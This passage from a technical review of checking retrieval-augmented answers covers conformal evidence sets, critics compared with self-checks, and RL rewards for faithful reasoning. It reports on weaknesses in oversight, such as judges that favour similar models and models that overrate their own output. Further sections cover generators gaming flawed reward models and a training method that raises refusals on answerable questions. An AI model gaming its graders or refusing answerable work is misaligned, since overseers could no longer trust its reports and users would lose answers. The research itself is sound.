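1. An entailment classifier estimates the probability p that a passage supports a claim. The passage's score is 1 − p, so a low score means strong support.
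2. The researchers collect n labeled claims that each have at least one supporting passage among those retrieved. For each claim, they record the lowest score among its true supporting passages.
3. They sort these n scores and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where α is the acceptable failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new claim, the support set contains every retrieved passage whose score is at or below the threshold.

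Suppose there are nine calibration claims, with scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.40 and 0.75, and α is 0.2. Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the threshold is the eighth score, 0.40. The support set for a new claim contains every passage with a support probability of at least 0.60. If the new claim comes from the same source as the other nine, the score of its best supporting passage is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten scores. The passage therefore has at least an 80% chance of being in the set.

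In general, the support set contains at least one truly supporting passage with probability at least 1 − α. The same procedure gives the same guarantee for refuting passages. If a claim has both kinds of evidence, both guarantees hold together with probability at least 1 − 2α. They hold even with a weak classifier, but the sets are then larger and less useful.

The guarantee holds only if the calibration claims and the new claim are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with random draws from one source. The search must also have retrieved a passage of the relevant kind, because calibration can't supply missing evidence.

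The method met its 90% target (α = 0.10) on VitaminC, a dataset in which different revisions of a Wikipedia paragraph support and refute the same claim. The support sets contained a supporting passage for 92.1% of the claims that had one, and the corresponding rate for refutation sets was 92.9%. The support sets averaged 3.26 passages, fewer than half of which supported the claim. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the rates were only 83.3% for support and 81.5% for refutation, although the calibration claims also came from FEVER. Shuffling the claims narrowed the gap, which suggests that the original order had put different kinds of claims in the calibration and test portions. Calibrating on FEVER and testing on VitaminC gave an even lower support rate of 77.9%.

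The verdict is a separate step with no guarantee. The system abstains if both sets are empty or if their strongest passages tie. Otherwise, it chooses the side with the strongest passage. On FEVER, it abstained on about 73% of the claims that lacked evidence. Requiring a wider margin between the sides raised accuracy on the claims it decided from 90.1% to 92.9% with a good classifier. With a weak classifier, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 36.3% because the most confident verdicts were often wrong.

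Jenkins and Cardei also ran a small pilot with live retrieval and a generator. The generator's answers contained 194 claims, 142 of which had neither supporting nor refuting evidence among the retrieved passages. The system abstained on none of the 142, and it labeled 54.5% of the claims without supporting evidence as supported. The pilot was an especially hard test because most of the 194 claims were remarks about missing context, which the calibration data didn't contain.

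The support threshold probably explains much of the failure to abstain. On VitaminC, with α at 0.10, it was 0.918, so a passage needed a support probability of only about 8% to enter the set. With eight passages per claim, at least one will often meet that requirement by chance. The requirement is low because the calibration was designed to avoid leaving out real evidence and used no claims that lack evidence. Limiting how often unsupported claims pass would require a second threshold, calibrated on labeled examples of those claims.

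## Whether a critic catches what the generator misses

If the generator already checks its own answers, a critic's recall on a shared test includes some errors that would never have reached a reader. A critic that finds only those errors adds computation and false alarms without reducing the number of errors readers see. The relevant measure is then the conditional catch rate, which is the critic's recall on errors that the self-check misses.

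### Why overall recall does not settle it

Suppose a generator's answers contain 100 errors, and its self-check finds 60 of them. A critic finds 75, but 55 of those are among the 60 that the self-check already found. The critic therefore catches 20 of the 40 errors the self-check missed, a conditional catch rate of 50%, and the two checks together find 80 errors.

The same recall of 75% is compatible with very different conditional rates.

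| Critic | Errors it finds | Among the 60 the self-check finds | Among the 40 the self-check passes | Conditional catch rate | Both checks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible overlap | 75 | 60 | 15 | 37.5% | 75 |
| The example above | 75 | 55 | 20 | 50% | 80 |
| Independent misses | 75 | 45 | 30 | 75% | 90 |
| Smallest possible overlap | 75 | 35 | 40 | 100% | 100 |
| Lower recall, little overlap | 50 | 15 | 35 | 87.5% | 95 |

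A critic's overall recall equals its recall on the errors the self-check missed only if the critic's misses are independent of the self-check's. The critic in the last row finds a third fewer errors than the others, but it catches more of the errors the self-check missed than most of them do.

Like recall, the conditional rate means little without the false-alarm rate on the same claims. Precision also falls after a self-check, because fewer errors remain. Suppose the 100 errors are among 1,000 claims, and each check wrongly flags 5% of the sound claims, independently of the other. On its own, the critic in the example correctly flags 75 claims and wrongly flags 45, so its precision is 63%. After the self-check, 40 errors and 855 sound claims remain. The critic then correctly flags 20 claims and wrongly flags about 43, so its precision falls to 32%.

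Repeating the self-check would also catch some of the errors it missed the first time, since a model's verdicts vary from run to run. A critic is worth training only if it beats repeated self-checking, which takes less compute.

### How a generator checks itself

The simplest self-check needs no training. In *Self-Refine* (2023), one model writes an answer, writes feedback on it, and revises the answer to fit the feedback, using a separate prompt for each step. It repeats the feedback and revision steps until it meets a stopping condition.

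In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a generator to check its own output. They had GPT-4 label examples with four kinds of marker: whether to search, whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the text (fully, partially or not at all), and how useful the answer is. They trained a critic on these labels, starting from Llama 2-7B, which they also used for the generator. The critic matched GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most kinds of marker. It inserted markers into the generator's training text, and the generator learned to write both the text and the markers.

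The critic is used only during training. Afterward, the generator writes a candidate sentence for each retrieved passage, grades every candidate with its own markers, and keeps those with the best combination of likelihood and grades. The generator probably learned to repeat the critic's mistakes in marking unsupported sentences as supported, so running the same critic on the finished answers would catch few of the errors that the generator's markers miss.

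A self-check can fail for several reasons. The generator may have written that Thomas Bouch designed the Forth Bridge because its memory links the two names, and the same memory makes the claim look right when it checks. It may also misread a passage both when writing and when checking, as could easily happen with the two scan periods in RAGTruth's ultrasound example. And a model may overrate its own text because it wrote it.

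### Rising scores for unchanged translations

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how far models overrate their own work. The main task was translating Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, which resembles document checking because the model compares its output with a source text. Each of six models translated 100 sentences per language, listed the errors in each translation, and revised it. Each minor error subtracted 1 point and each major error 5, with a minimum score of −25. The bias is the average of the model's score minus the true score, so a positive bias means the model scores its own work too highly.

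For 50 of the Yoruba translations, a graduate student supplied the true scores.

| Bias, in points out of 25 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original translation | 8.1 | 19.6 | 9.6 |
| After ten rounds of revision | 14.6 | 21.9 | 17.6 |

The translations did not measurably improve. For example, one sentence was about 4-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4's translation described four rats without diabetes that had developed it, and both the student and GPT-4 scored it −11. Two revisions later, GPT-4 had replaced "At this point" with "Presently" and "added" with "elaborated". GPT-4 scored this version a perfect 0, while the student still scored it −11.

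The growth in bias is weaker evidence of self-preference than it looks. The procedure kept a revision only if the model's own score went up, so it selected for overestimates. A judge with somewhat noisy scores but no preference for its own text would show the same pattern. Xu and colleagues saw the effect of selection directly when they had Llama-2-7B choose the best of several of its own translations. The bias rose from 8.8 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. An external critic would have the same problem if its scores decided which revision to keep.

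In another experiment, which bears more closely on preference, they took 100 of a different system's translations, which GPT-4 and Gemini scored too harshly, and asked each model to paraphrase them without trying to improve them. Bias rose for every model, mainly because the paraphrases were worse than the originals but the models rated them as better. This is consistent with models preferring their own style, and also with the simpler explanation that a model has trouble noticing errors it has just introduced.

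Feedback from an outside model lowered the bias and led to real improvements. But that model had access to a reference translation, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a different judge from the benefit of new information. A critic in a RAG system normally has no extra information, because it gets the same passages as the generator.

### The same mistake in a user's message

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, kept the model and the information fixed and changed only where the error appeared. A question might be 1 + 1, with the answer 3. In one condition, the 3 was in the model's own unfinished reply, and the model continued from there. In the other, the same words were in the user's message, and the model replied. The measure is

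blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer. A value of 0 means that the position of the error makes no difference, and 1 means that the model corrects only the user. The table shows averages for 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering.

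| Test | Error in own reply | Error in user's message | Own reply, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| Math word problems with inserted errors | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder math with errors from real model solutions | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

For the word problems, these averages give 1 − 18.3 / 88.1 = 0.79. The average blind spot was 64.5%. Since the models could usually correct the same error in someone else's message, lack of knowledge doesn't explain the gap. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap.

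Tsui traced the gap partly to training data. Common instruction datasets contain almost no examples of a writer noticing and correcting a mistake. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that contain such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. The two conditions also produce a consistent difference in the model's activations. Shifting the activations toward the user-message state raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect.

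The 64.5% figure does not mean that self-checks miss that share of errors. Self-Refine asks for feedback in a new prompt, with the answer as text to examine, which is closer to the user-message condition. Self-RAG's markers appear in the middle of the generator's own output, which is closer to the other condition, although the generator was trained to write them. The figure is also a poor guide to generators that reason before they answer, because reasoning models showed little or no blind spot.

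The results for natural errors are more relevant to critics, and much less encouraging. Tsui collected mistakes that three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters had made on math and factual questions and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own mistakes as if a user had written them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. This is the closest published analogue to a conditional catch rate, with the same model as both generator and critic. The comparison is loose because a model could notice an error without finding the right answer, and because the models had no documents to consult. Some samples were also small. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3% of its 76 factual errors, with a margin of error nearly as large.

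The contrast between the two results makes sense because the inserted errors were mostly in problems that the models could solve with a prompt to look again, while the natural errors were in problems that the model had already failed once. A self-check in a new prompt takes little compute and helps with slips, but it seems to recover few of the errors that a small model makes because the question is too hard for it.

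### Errors that different models share

A critic with different weights might not have the same gaps as the generator, but different models fail on the same items more often than one might expect, which limits how much this helps. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

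Suppose a critic answers each question itself and flags the generator's answer if it differs. Suppose also that the critic is wrong on half of the questions the generator gets wrong. If the two give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the critic misses 30% of the generator's errors. If it picked its wrong answers at random, it would miss about 17%.

Choosing a critic from another company helps only a little. Kim and colleagues found that, after accounting for accuracy, two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers 2 points more often on the smaller leaderboard and 7 points more often on the larger one, where the analysis also accounted for other features such as architecture. When both models were more accurate, their errors also matched more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong,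 although neither company has announced a connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether shared errors affect a model's judgments. Their measure of similarity builds on a simpler one:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Out of 1,000 questions, each model gets 100 wrong, and both miss the same 55, compared with 10 if their errors were independent. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

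Nine judge models then marked free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong, without seeing the reference answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers right but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%. Similarity and score were still correlated after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with coefficients between 0.35 and 0.65. They also report that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve.

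Neither study gave the judges any documents. A critic that can read Passage B doesn't need to remember who designed the Forth Bridge, so gaps in knowledge that it shares with the generator should do less harm. But facts that both models know can also lead to errors, which neither study measured. If both know that the bridge became a World Heritage Site in 2015, the generator may add this fact without support from the retrieved passages, and the critic may accept it because it is true. Training on support labels is meant to teach the critic to flag such claims, and a stronger model may need that training more because it knows more facts.

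### Critics that found what people missed

Early work on trained critics measured them against people, aiming to help humans supervise models. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained one model both to summarize a passage on a given topic and to criticize such summaries. In one experiment, people wrote summaries with a deliberate, hidden flaw, and other people looked for problems alone or with eight critiques from the model. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques. If the critiques never caused anyone to overlook a flaw, they helped people find about a quarter of the flaws they would otherwise have missed, since (45 − 27) / (100 − 27) ≈ 25%.

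Saunders and colleagues also found that the model could detect flaws that it did not mention in its critiques. They had it write two summaries, estimate the probability that each was flawed, and write a critique of each. People then graded the critiques for validity and severity. The model's probabilities were a more reliable guide to the better summary than the graded critiques, and the gap did not shrink in larger models.

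Both results come from checking text against a passage, so they should carry over to RAG better than results from math. Because a critic can detect flaws that it doesn't state, it may write no objection to an answer even when it gives a high probability of error, and a system that reads only the critique would lose that information. But most of the critiques were about missing content, which a check for support ignores. The planted-flaw experiment also compares the model with people told to read no more of the passage than they needed, not with the model's own self-check.

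McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to critique computer code. Contractors put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and ranked critiques of the altered code. The researchers then trained CriticGPT by reinforcement learning, using a model of those rankings to set the reward. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although they had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT also invented problems more often than the contractors did.

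The contractors had instructions to check that a language-model critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. For much of the data, this critic was ChatGPT, which came from the same starting checkpoint as CriticGPT. The training examples were therefore weighted toward errors that the untrained model sometimes misses, which is close to training for a high conditional catch rate. RAG researchers could collect errors the same way by keeping only the unsupported claims that a generator's self-check misses. The self-play reward of Yang and colleagues is similar, but it favors errors that the current critic misses, regardless of whether a self-check would catch them.

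McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a human rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated flawless answers without critiques, the rating fell that far only 6% of the time. The critic clearly helped find errors that a first check had missed. However, the 24% is a precision, because it is a share of the critic's flags. The conditional catch rate can't be calculated without the number of errors that remained in the answers CriticGPT passed, which nobody knows. The reviewers had also just read an argument against the answer, which may have lowered some ratings by itself.

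### A self-check on retrieved passages

The closest test on RAG answers is *Generate but Verify* (Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, 2025). Its systems return an answer and a prediction of whether the passages support it. The short factual questions come from Natural Questions, the search benchmark NoMIRACL and the biomedical collection BioASQ. An answer counts as supported if it matches the reference answer and the passages contain that reference answer.

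The scores treat supported answers as the positive class, whereas critics are usually scored on detecting unsupported ones. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are supported. Recall is the share of answerable questions for which the system generates and accepts a supported answer, so it depends on the generator as well as the check. The table gives F1, averaged over the three question sets.

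| Method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 61.9 | 66.4 | 67.7 |
| Generator judges the passages before answering | 62.8 | 70.2 | 68.3 |
| Generator reasons, then answers or declines | 63.8 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| Check after answering | 64.5 | 70.8 | 72.5 |

Checking after the answer worked best for every model, but the last row mixes two kinds of check. A separate entailment classifier with less than a billion parameters checked Llama-3-8B's answers, while the two large models checked their own. Checking added 2.6 points to Llama-3-8B's score and 4.4 and 4.8 points to the large models' scores. The large models' gains show that a large model can usefully check its own answers against passages without any training for the task. They don't show that self-checks are better than separate ones, because the generators also differed in size.

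The lead over declining to answer is less certain. For checks that return a confidence score, Filice and colleagues report the best F1 over all possible thresholds on the test questions, which gives these checks an advantage over a plain refusal. With Qwen2.5-72B, the lead was only 0.2 points.

The paper reports how well each method does, but not how often one check catches errors that another misses. The data to calculate this for Llama-3-8B must have existed during the experiment, because the generator's judgment of the passages and the classifier's judgment of the answer covered the same answers. A table of the four combinations of these judgments, split by whether the answer was supported, would have shown how often the classifier catches errors missed by at least one kind of self-check.

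### Different weights, different training or a fresh look

Someone choosing between a critic and a better self-check needs to know where a critic's advantage comes from. It could come from different weights, which may not share the generator's gaps, from training in how to check, or from reading the answer as a new text. Most published comparisons change more than one of these.

| Comparison | Different starting weights | Different training | Fresh look at the text | Other changes |
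|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsui: error in own reply or in a user's message | No | No | Yes | None |
| McAleese and colleagues: CriticGPT or a similarly trained ChatGPT | No | Yes | No, both have one | None intended |
| Xu and colleagues: own or external feedback | Yes | Yes | No, both have one | External model sees a reference |
| Filice and colleagues: small generator's own check or a classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the classifier sees the answer |

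The cleanest evidence is for the effect of a fresh look, which makes a large difference for inserted errors but a small one for natural errors, at least in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Tsui tested on their own mistakes.

Of the ways to improve a critic on naturally occurring errors, training has the best evidence. ChatGPT had received far more training than CriticGPT, so McAleese and colleagues also trained a version of ChatGPT from the same checkpoint on a smaller scale. On naturally occurring bugs, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this version. Without critic training, matching CriticGPT on inserted bugs would have taken roughly 30 times as much pre-training. The main doubt is whether these gains carry over to documents. A programmer can often confirm a bug by running the code, but labels for whether evidence supports an answer are noisier, and a critic may learn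 less from them.

The evidence for giving the critic different weights from the generator is mostly indirect. Goel and colleagues found that models that make similar errors judge each other too generously, but they compared existing models, which also differ in training. None of these comparisons holds the training fixed and changes only the base model. The studies of RAG critics don't do this either. AlignRAG outperformed Self-Refine, and CRITIC-R1 outperformed further training of the generator, but both results measure the accuracy of final answers. In Yang and colleagues' study, the critic and the error writer share a base model, but the main test uses answers from other models.

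None of the studies cited here reports the conditional catch rate for answers based on retrieved documents, but researchers could measure it with RAGTruth. By the rates in RAGTruth, its test set has about 940 faulty answers, roughly 850 of them written by open models. Researchers could have each of those models check its own answers in a fresh prompt, then run a trained critic on the answers it passed, with both set to the same false-alarm rate. Adding an untrained model from another family and a critic trained from the generator's own weights would distinguish between the three explanations.

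If the self-checks missed 40% of the 850, about 340 answers would remain to test the critic on, enough to estimate a rate near 50% to within about five points. The result would apply to small models from 2023. For a newer generator with errors in 5% of its answers and a self-check that catches 60% of those errors, finding 340 missed errors would require labeling about 17,000 answers.

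## Checking reasoning steps and using the verdicts to train the generator

Most critics described so far judge the final answer. Many generators now write out their reasoning first, and they can reach a right answer through steps that the passages do not support. Four systems published since October 2025 check those steps and use the verdicts as rewards for training the generator. This training risks pushing the generator toward whatever the critic accepts, even when the passages do not support it.

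### Right answers from unsupported steps

Consider a two-hop question: when did the railway bridge that Benjamin Baker helped design open? Passage B links Baker to the Forth Bridge, and Passage A gives the opening date. A generator might reason like this:

| Output | Evidence in the passages |
|---|---|
| Step 1: Baker helped design the Tay Bridge. | None. Passage B has the Forth Bridge. |
| Step 2: The Tay Bridge opened in 1890. | None. Passage A gives that year for the Forth Bridge. |
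| Answer: 1890 | Passages A and B together |

A critic that reads only the question, the passages and the answer should accept this output. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers would make the whole output more likely, including both false steps. The generator could then answer a later question about the Tay Bridge incorrectly.

*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of a model reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B was asked for the average income in the home country of the creator of *MacGruder and Loud*. It correctly identified the creator as Aaron Spelling, but then confused him with a Lorraine Crosby from another document and concluded that he was English. It still gave the average American income, $59,039, which was correct.

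Small models do this often. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-32B to check every sentence of two models' reasoning about news articles.

| Share of outputs | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is supported | 67.4% | 92.0% |
| Every sentence of the reasoning is supported | 6.0% | 28.4% |
| Every sentence that matters to the answer is supported | 39.1% | 52.9% |

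The middle row is very strict, because a single stray remark makes a long chain of reasoning fail. The last row is more informative, and it still shows that many supported answers rest on unsupported steps.

To see whether such steps do harm, Nie and colleagues took correct answers with unsupported reasoning and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the false steps. The smaller model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of these questions and the larger one to 48.8%. These rates are inflated because, of the five questions written for each case, the researchers kept the one that caused the most errors. A fairer test would compare these questions with ones chosen the same way but based on supported steps.

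### The links that VERITAS checks

*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studies search agents, which are generators that decide when to search and what to search for. An agent repeatedly reasons, writes queries and reads the retrieved passages until it gives an answer. The paper's system, VERITAS, defines three links in this sequence.

| Link | What it requires | How VERITAS scores it |
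|---|---|---|
| Reasoning to search | The query follows from the reasoning just before it. | An entailment classifier |
| Information to reasoning | The reasoning uses the passages just retrieved. | A language-model judge, or a smaller model trained to copy it |
| Reasoning to answer | The last piece of reasoning supports the answer. | A text search for the answer in that reasoning |

Agents trained only on correct answers can have nearly the same accuracy but differ widely in how often their reasoning uses the retrieved passages. On HotpotQA, Search-R1 matched the reference answer 43.3% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that its reasoning used the passages 56.4% of the time. A version of Search-R1 with an added reward for correct formatting matched the reference answer 43.6% of the time, but Claude judged that its reasoning used the passages only 23.6% of the time. This version often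 wrote its next query without discussing the passages it had just retrieved. For a third agent, DeSA-7B, the two rates were 42.4% and 16.0%.

Calling a large judge for every output during training would be slow and expensive, so Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller reward model to judge the link from information to reasoning. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to label 27,000 examples from Search-R1 and trained Qwen2.5-14B on 24,000 of them. On the other 3,000, the trained model matched Claude's labels 89.9% of the time. Claude matched its own labels only 92.0% of the time when it judged the same examples again, so there was little room to do better.

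One of the researchers then labeled 100 examples by hand. The small model agreed with 91 of these labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 85. A student model can outperform its teacher when some of the teacher's mistakes are random, because training averages them out. But the gap is only six examples, and one person labeled them all, so it could also be due to chance.

The agreement is also on a fairly easy question. Zhou and colleagues define the link as a valid summary of the passages or deduction from them, but the judge is prompted to check only whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information. A step such as "According to Passage B, Baker helped design the Tay Bridge" misreports the passage but still considers it, so a judge that follows the prompt literally would accept it. VERITAS therefore rewards something weaker than support.

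### What the search agent learned

Zhou and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained it with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method that uses a separate model, where GRPO uses a group average, to estimate how good an output is. The reward is

reward = correct answer + 0.05 × information to reasoning + 0.02 × reasoning to answer

The reward leaves out the link from reasoning to search because existing agents already did well on it. If each score is at most 1, a wrong answer with perfect reasoning earns 0.07, while a right answer with bad reasoning earns 1. The two small terms therefore mostly distinguish between outputs whose answers are equally good. They start at zero and phase in after the first pass through the training data.

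The table gives averages over seven question sets, in percent.

| Reward | Correct answers | Information to reasoning | Reasoning to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only (Search-R1) | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| With information to reasoning | 44.7 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
| With reasoning to answer | 43.9 | 65.2 | 86.5 |
| With both | 44.5 | 69.3 | 87.0 |

Accuracy did not fall, and the small gain over Search-R1 is probably real, because three more runs of the version in the second row scored between 44.2% and 44.6%.

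Zhou and colleagues conclude that better reasoning led to better answers, but the results for individual question sets don't fit that explanation well. On Natural Questions, the information-to-reasoning score rose by 17.1 points and accuracy by only 0.4. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the same score rose by 0.5 points and accuracy by 4.2. Search-R1 with the formatting reward got most of that 4.2-point gain too, even though its reasoning used the passages much less often, so something other than greater use of the passages must explain much of the improvement on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

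### Rules and a judge in CRAFT

CRAFT (Liu and colleagues, February 2026) gives the generator a fixed set of documents, some relevant and some distracting. The generator writes a plan, a list of the documents it will rely on, its reasoning and an answer. GRPO trains the generator on the sum of four rewards, each worth at most 1.

1. The format reward is 1 if all the fields are present and in order.
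2. The citation reward is 1 if the list contains exactly the documents that the dataset marks as evidence, 0.5 if it overlaps with them, and 0 otherwise.
3. The answer reward is 1 for a match with the reference answer.
4. The faithfulness reward is the average of four yes-or-no verdicts from a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The reasoning should follow the plan, cite only the listed documents, lead to the answer, and make claims that the cited documents support.

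The $59,039 output fails all four of the judge's checks but would still receive the full reward for its answer. GRPO would favor an output with the same answer and sound reasoning, because its total reward would be higher.

Liu and colleagues also trained a version without the judge's reward. In the table, "passed" is the share of outputs that the judge found consistent and supported overall.

| Qwen2.5-7B | MuSiQue: correct | MuSiQue: passed | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: passed | 2WikiMultiHopQA: correct | 2WikiMultiHopQA: passed |
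|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.8% | 58.5% | 56.5% | 83.3% | 57.9% | 76.9% |
| CRAFT without the judge's reward | 51.5% | 82.0% | 62.5% | 94.8% | 76.5% | 94.7% |
| CRAFT | 53.1% | 83.9% | 64.1% | 96.3% | 78.2% | 96.8% |

Accuracy rose along with faithfulness, but most of the improvement came from the rules. On MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four hops, the rules account for 23.5 of the 25.4 points gained in pass rate. The judge's reward added about two points to both measures and made training 22.6% longer. This small gain appeared on all three datasets with each of four output formats.

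The citation and answer rewards need training questions with known evidence and answers, which a company's own documents usually don't come with. In the two formats without a citation list, and so without a citation reward, the judge's reward still added only 1.5 to 2.3 points to the pass rate, although it might be expected to matter more when some of this information is missing.

CRAFT's reasoning was much weaker on unfamiliar material. On news questions it hadn't trained on, the pass rate rose from 19.0% to 48.7%, so more than half of the outputs still failed.

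### Two methods named FaithRL

In February 2026, two separate groups used the name FaithRL for methods that assign credit step by step. In Nie and colleagues' version, HHEM-2.1, a classifier from Vectara, checks each sentence of the reasoning against the passages. When it finds an unsupported sentence, the program cuts the output there, and the generator tries again from the last supported sentence. GRPO can then compare two continuations of the same beginning and attribute the difference in reward to the text after the cut.

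*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks steps against a list of facts needed for the answer. MuSiQue divides each question into single-hop questions with answers, and Llama-3.3-70B rewrites these as statements. For the Baker question, the list would be "Benjamin Baker helped design the Forth Bridge" and "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890". The same model then checks whether each step uses only facts from the list. This is stricter than checking for support, because a step that accurately reports an irrelevant passage fails. Gui and colleagues intend this, since a chain of true but irrelevant statements does not establish the answer.

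The two versions also assign credit differently. "Right" and "wrong" in this table are a simplification for Gui and colleagues' method, which assigns credit according to whether an output's reward is above or below its group's average.

| Answer | Step | Nie and colleagues | Gui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Passes the check | Reward | Reward |
| Right | Fails the check | Penalty | No credit |
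| Wrong | Passes the check | Penalty | No penalty |
| Wrong | Fails the check | Penalty | Penalty |

Suppose a generator correctly links Baker to the Forth Bridge but then wrongly answers 1880. Nie and colleagues' rewards penalize the correct step along with the mistake, while Gui and colleagues' method does not penalize the correct step.

Nie and colleagues tested their method on five question sets. Accuracy is word overlap with the reference answer.

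| | DeepSeek 1.5B: supported answers | DeepSeek 1.5B: accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B: supported answers | Qwen3-1.7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.2 | 44.9 | 90.1 | 69.3 |
| GRPO, answer reward only | 77.3 | 38.7 | 81.8 | 69.9 |
| FaithRL | 79.8 | 62.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |

Both measures improved for both models, but much of the gain depends on cutting and resampling. Without them, 67.2% of the DeepSeek model's answers were supported, hardly more than before training, although its accuracy still rose to 54.3.

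### The cost of refusing more often

Compared with plain GRPO, Gui and colleagues' method raised overall correctness from 80.7% to 84.3% with Llama-3.1-8B and left it almost unchanged with Qwen2.5-7B, at 82.4% instead of 82.8%. But half of the test questions lack a document needed to answer them, and a refusal counts as correct on those. The results look different when the two halves are scored separately.

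| Average over three question sets | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Unanswerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 78.2% | 16.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FaithRL | 70.7% | 8.7% | 94.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 80.2% | 13.3% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FaithRL | 77.0% | 11.3% | 91.7% |

On answerable questions, accuracy fell by nearly eight points with Qwen and about three with Llama. Wrong answers also became rarer, so the method may still be worthwhile where a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal.

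Part of the explanation is the reward for the final answer. If the untrained model answers a share x of the questions correctly and a share y wrongly, a right answer earns y, a wrong one costs x, and refusing an answerable question earns 0. On MuSiQue, untrained Qwen was correct 59.2% of the time and wrong 16.3% of the time. With those rates, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only if

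0.163p − 0.592(1 − p) > 0

where p is the chance of being right. That means p must be above 0.78, so on an answerable question the generator does better to refuse when it is 70% sure.

The step-by-step credit can also reduce accuracy. When Gui and colleagues added it to GRPO's ordinary answer reward, Qwen's overall correctness dropped from 82.8% to 77.8%. When they added it to the reward that favors refusals, correctness rose from 79.8% to 82.4%. In these experiments, its effect on accuracy depended on the answer reward it was added to.

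### Whether the generator learns to satisfy the critic

A reward model makes systematic mistakes, and reinforcement learning will train the generator to exploit them, as the error writer in Hallucination Self-Play exploited its noisy critic. The reward model's score can therefore rise even when the reasoning hasn't improved. A different judge can help detect this, but only one of the four studies used one to score the trained generator's reasoning.

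| System | Judge that sets the reward | Judge that scores the reasoning after training |
|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | 14B model trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels | The same model |
| CRAFT | Qwen3-30B-A3B | The same model, plus people for a sample |
| FaithRL (Nie and colleagues) | HHEM-2.1 | Qwen3-32B |
| FaithRL (Gui and colleagues) | Llama-3.3-70B | The same model |

HARPO, whose critic also rewarded the generator and counted its errors, has the same problem as the three systems that reuse their judge.

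Nie and colleagues have the strongest evidence. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, which was not used to compute the rewards, the share of unsupported sentences in the DeepSeek model's reasoning fell from 21.0% to 7.5% when the answer was right and from 40.6% to 13.9% when it was wrong. Padding the reasoning with easily supported sentences would also lower these shares, but it does not explain the fall from 19.3% to 5.0% among the sentences that matter to a right answer. Qwen3-32B and the judge used for the rewards may still make some of the same mistakes, as different language models often do.

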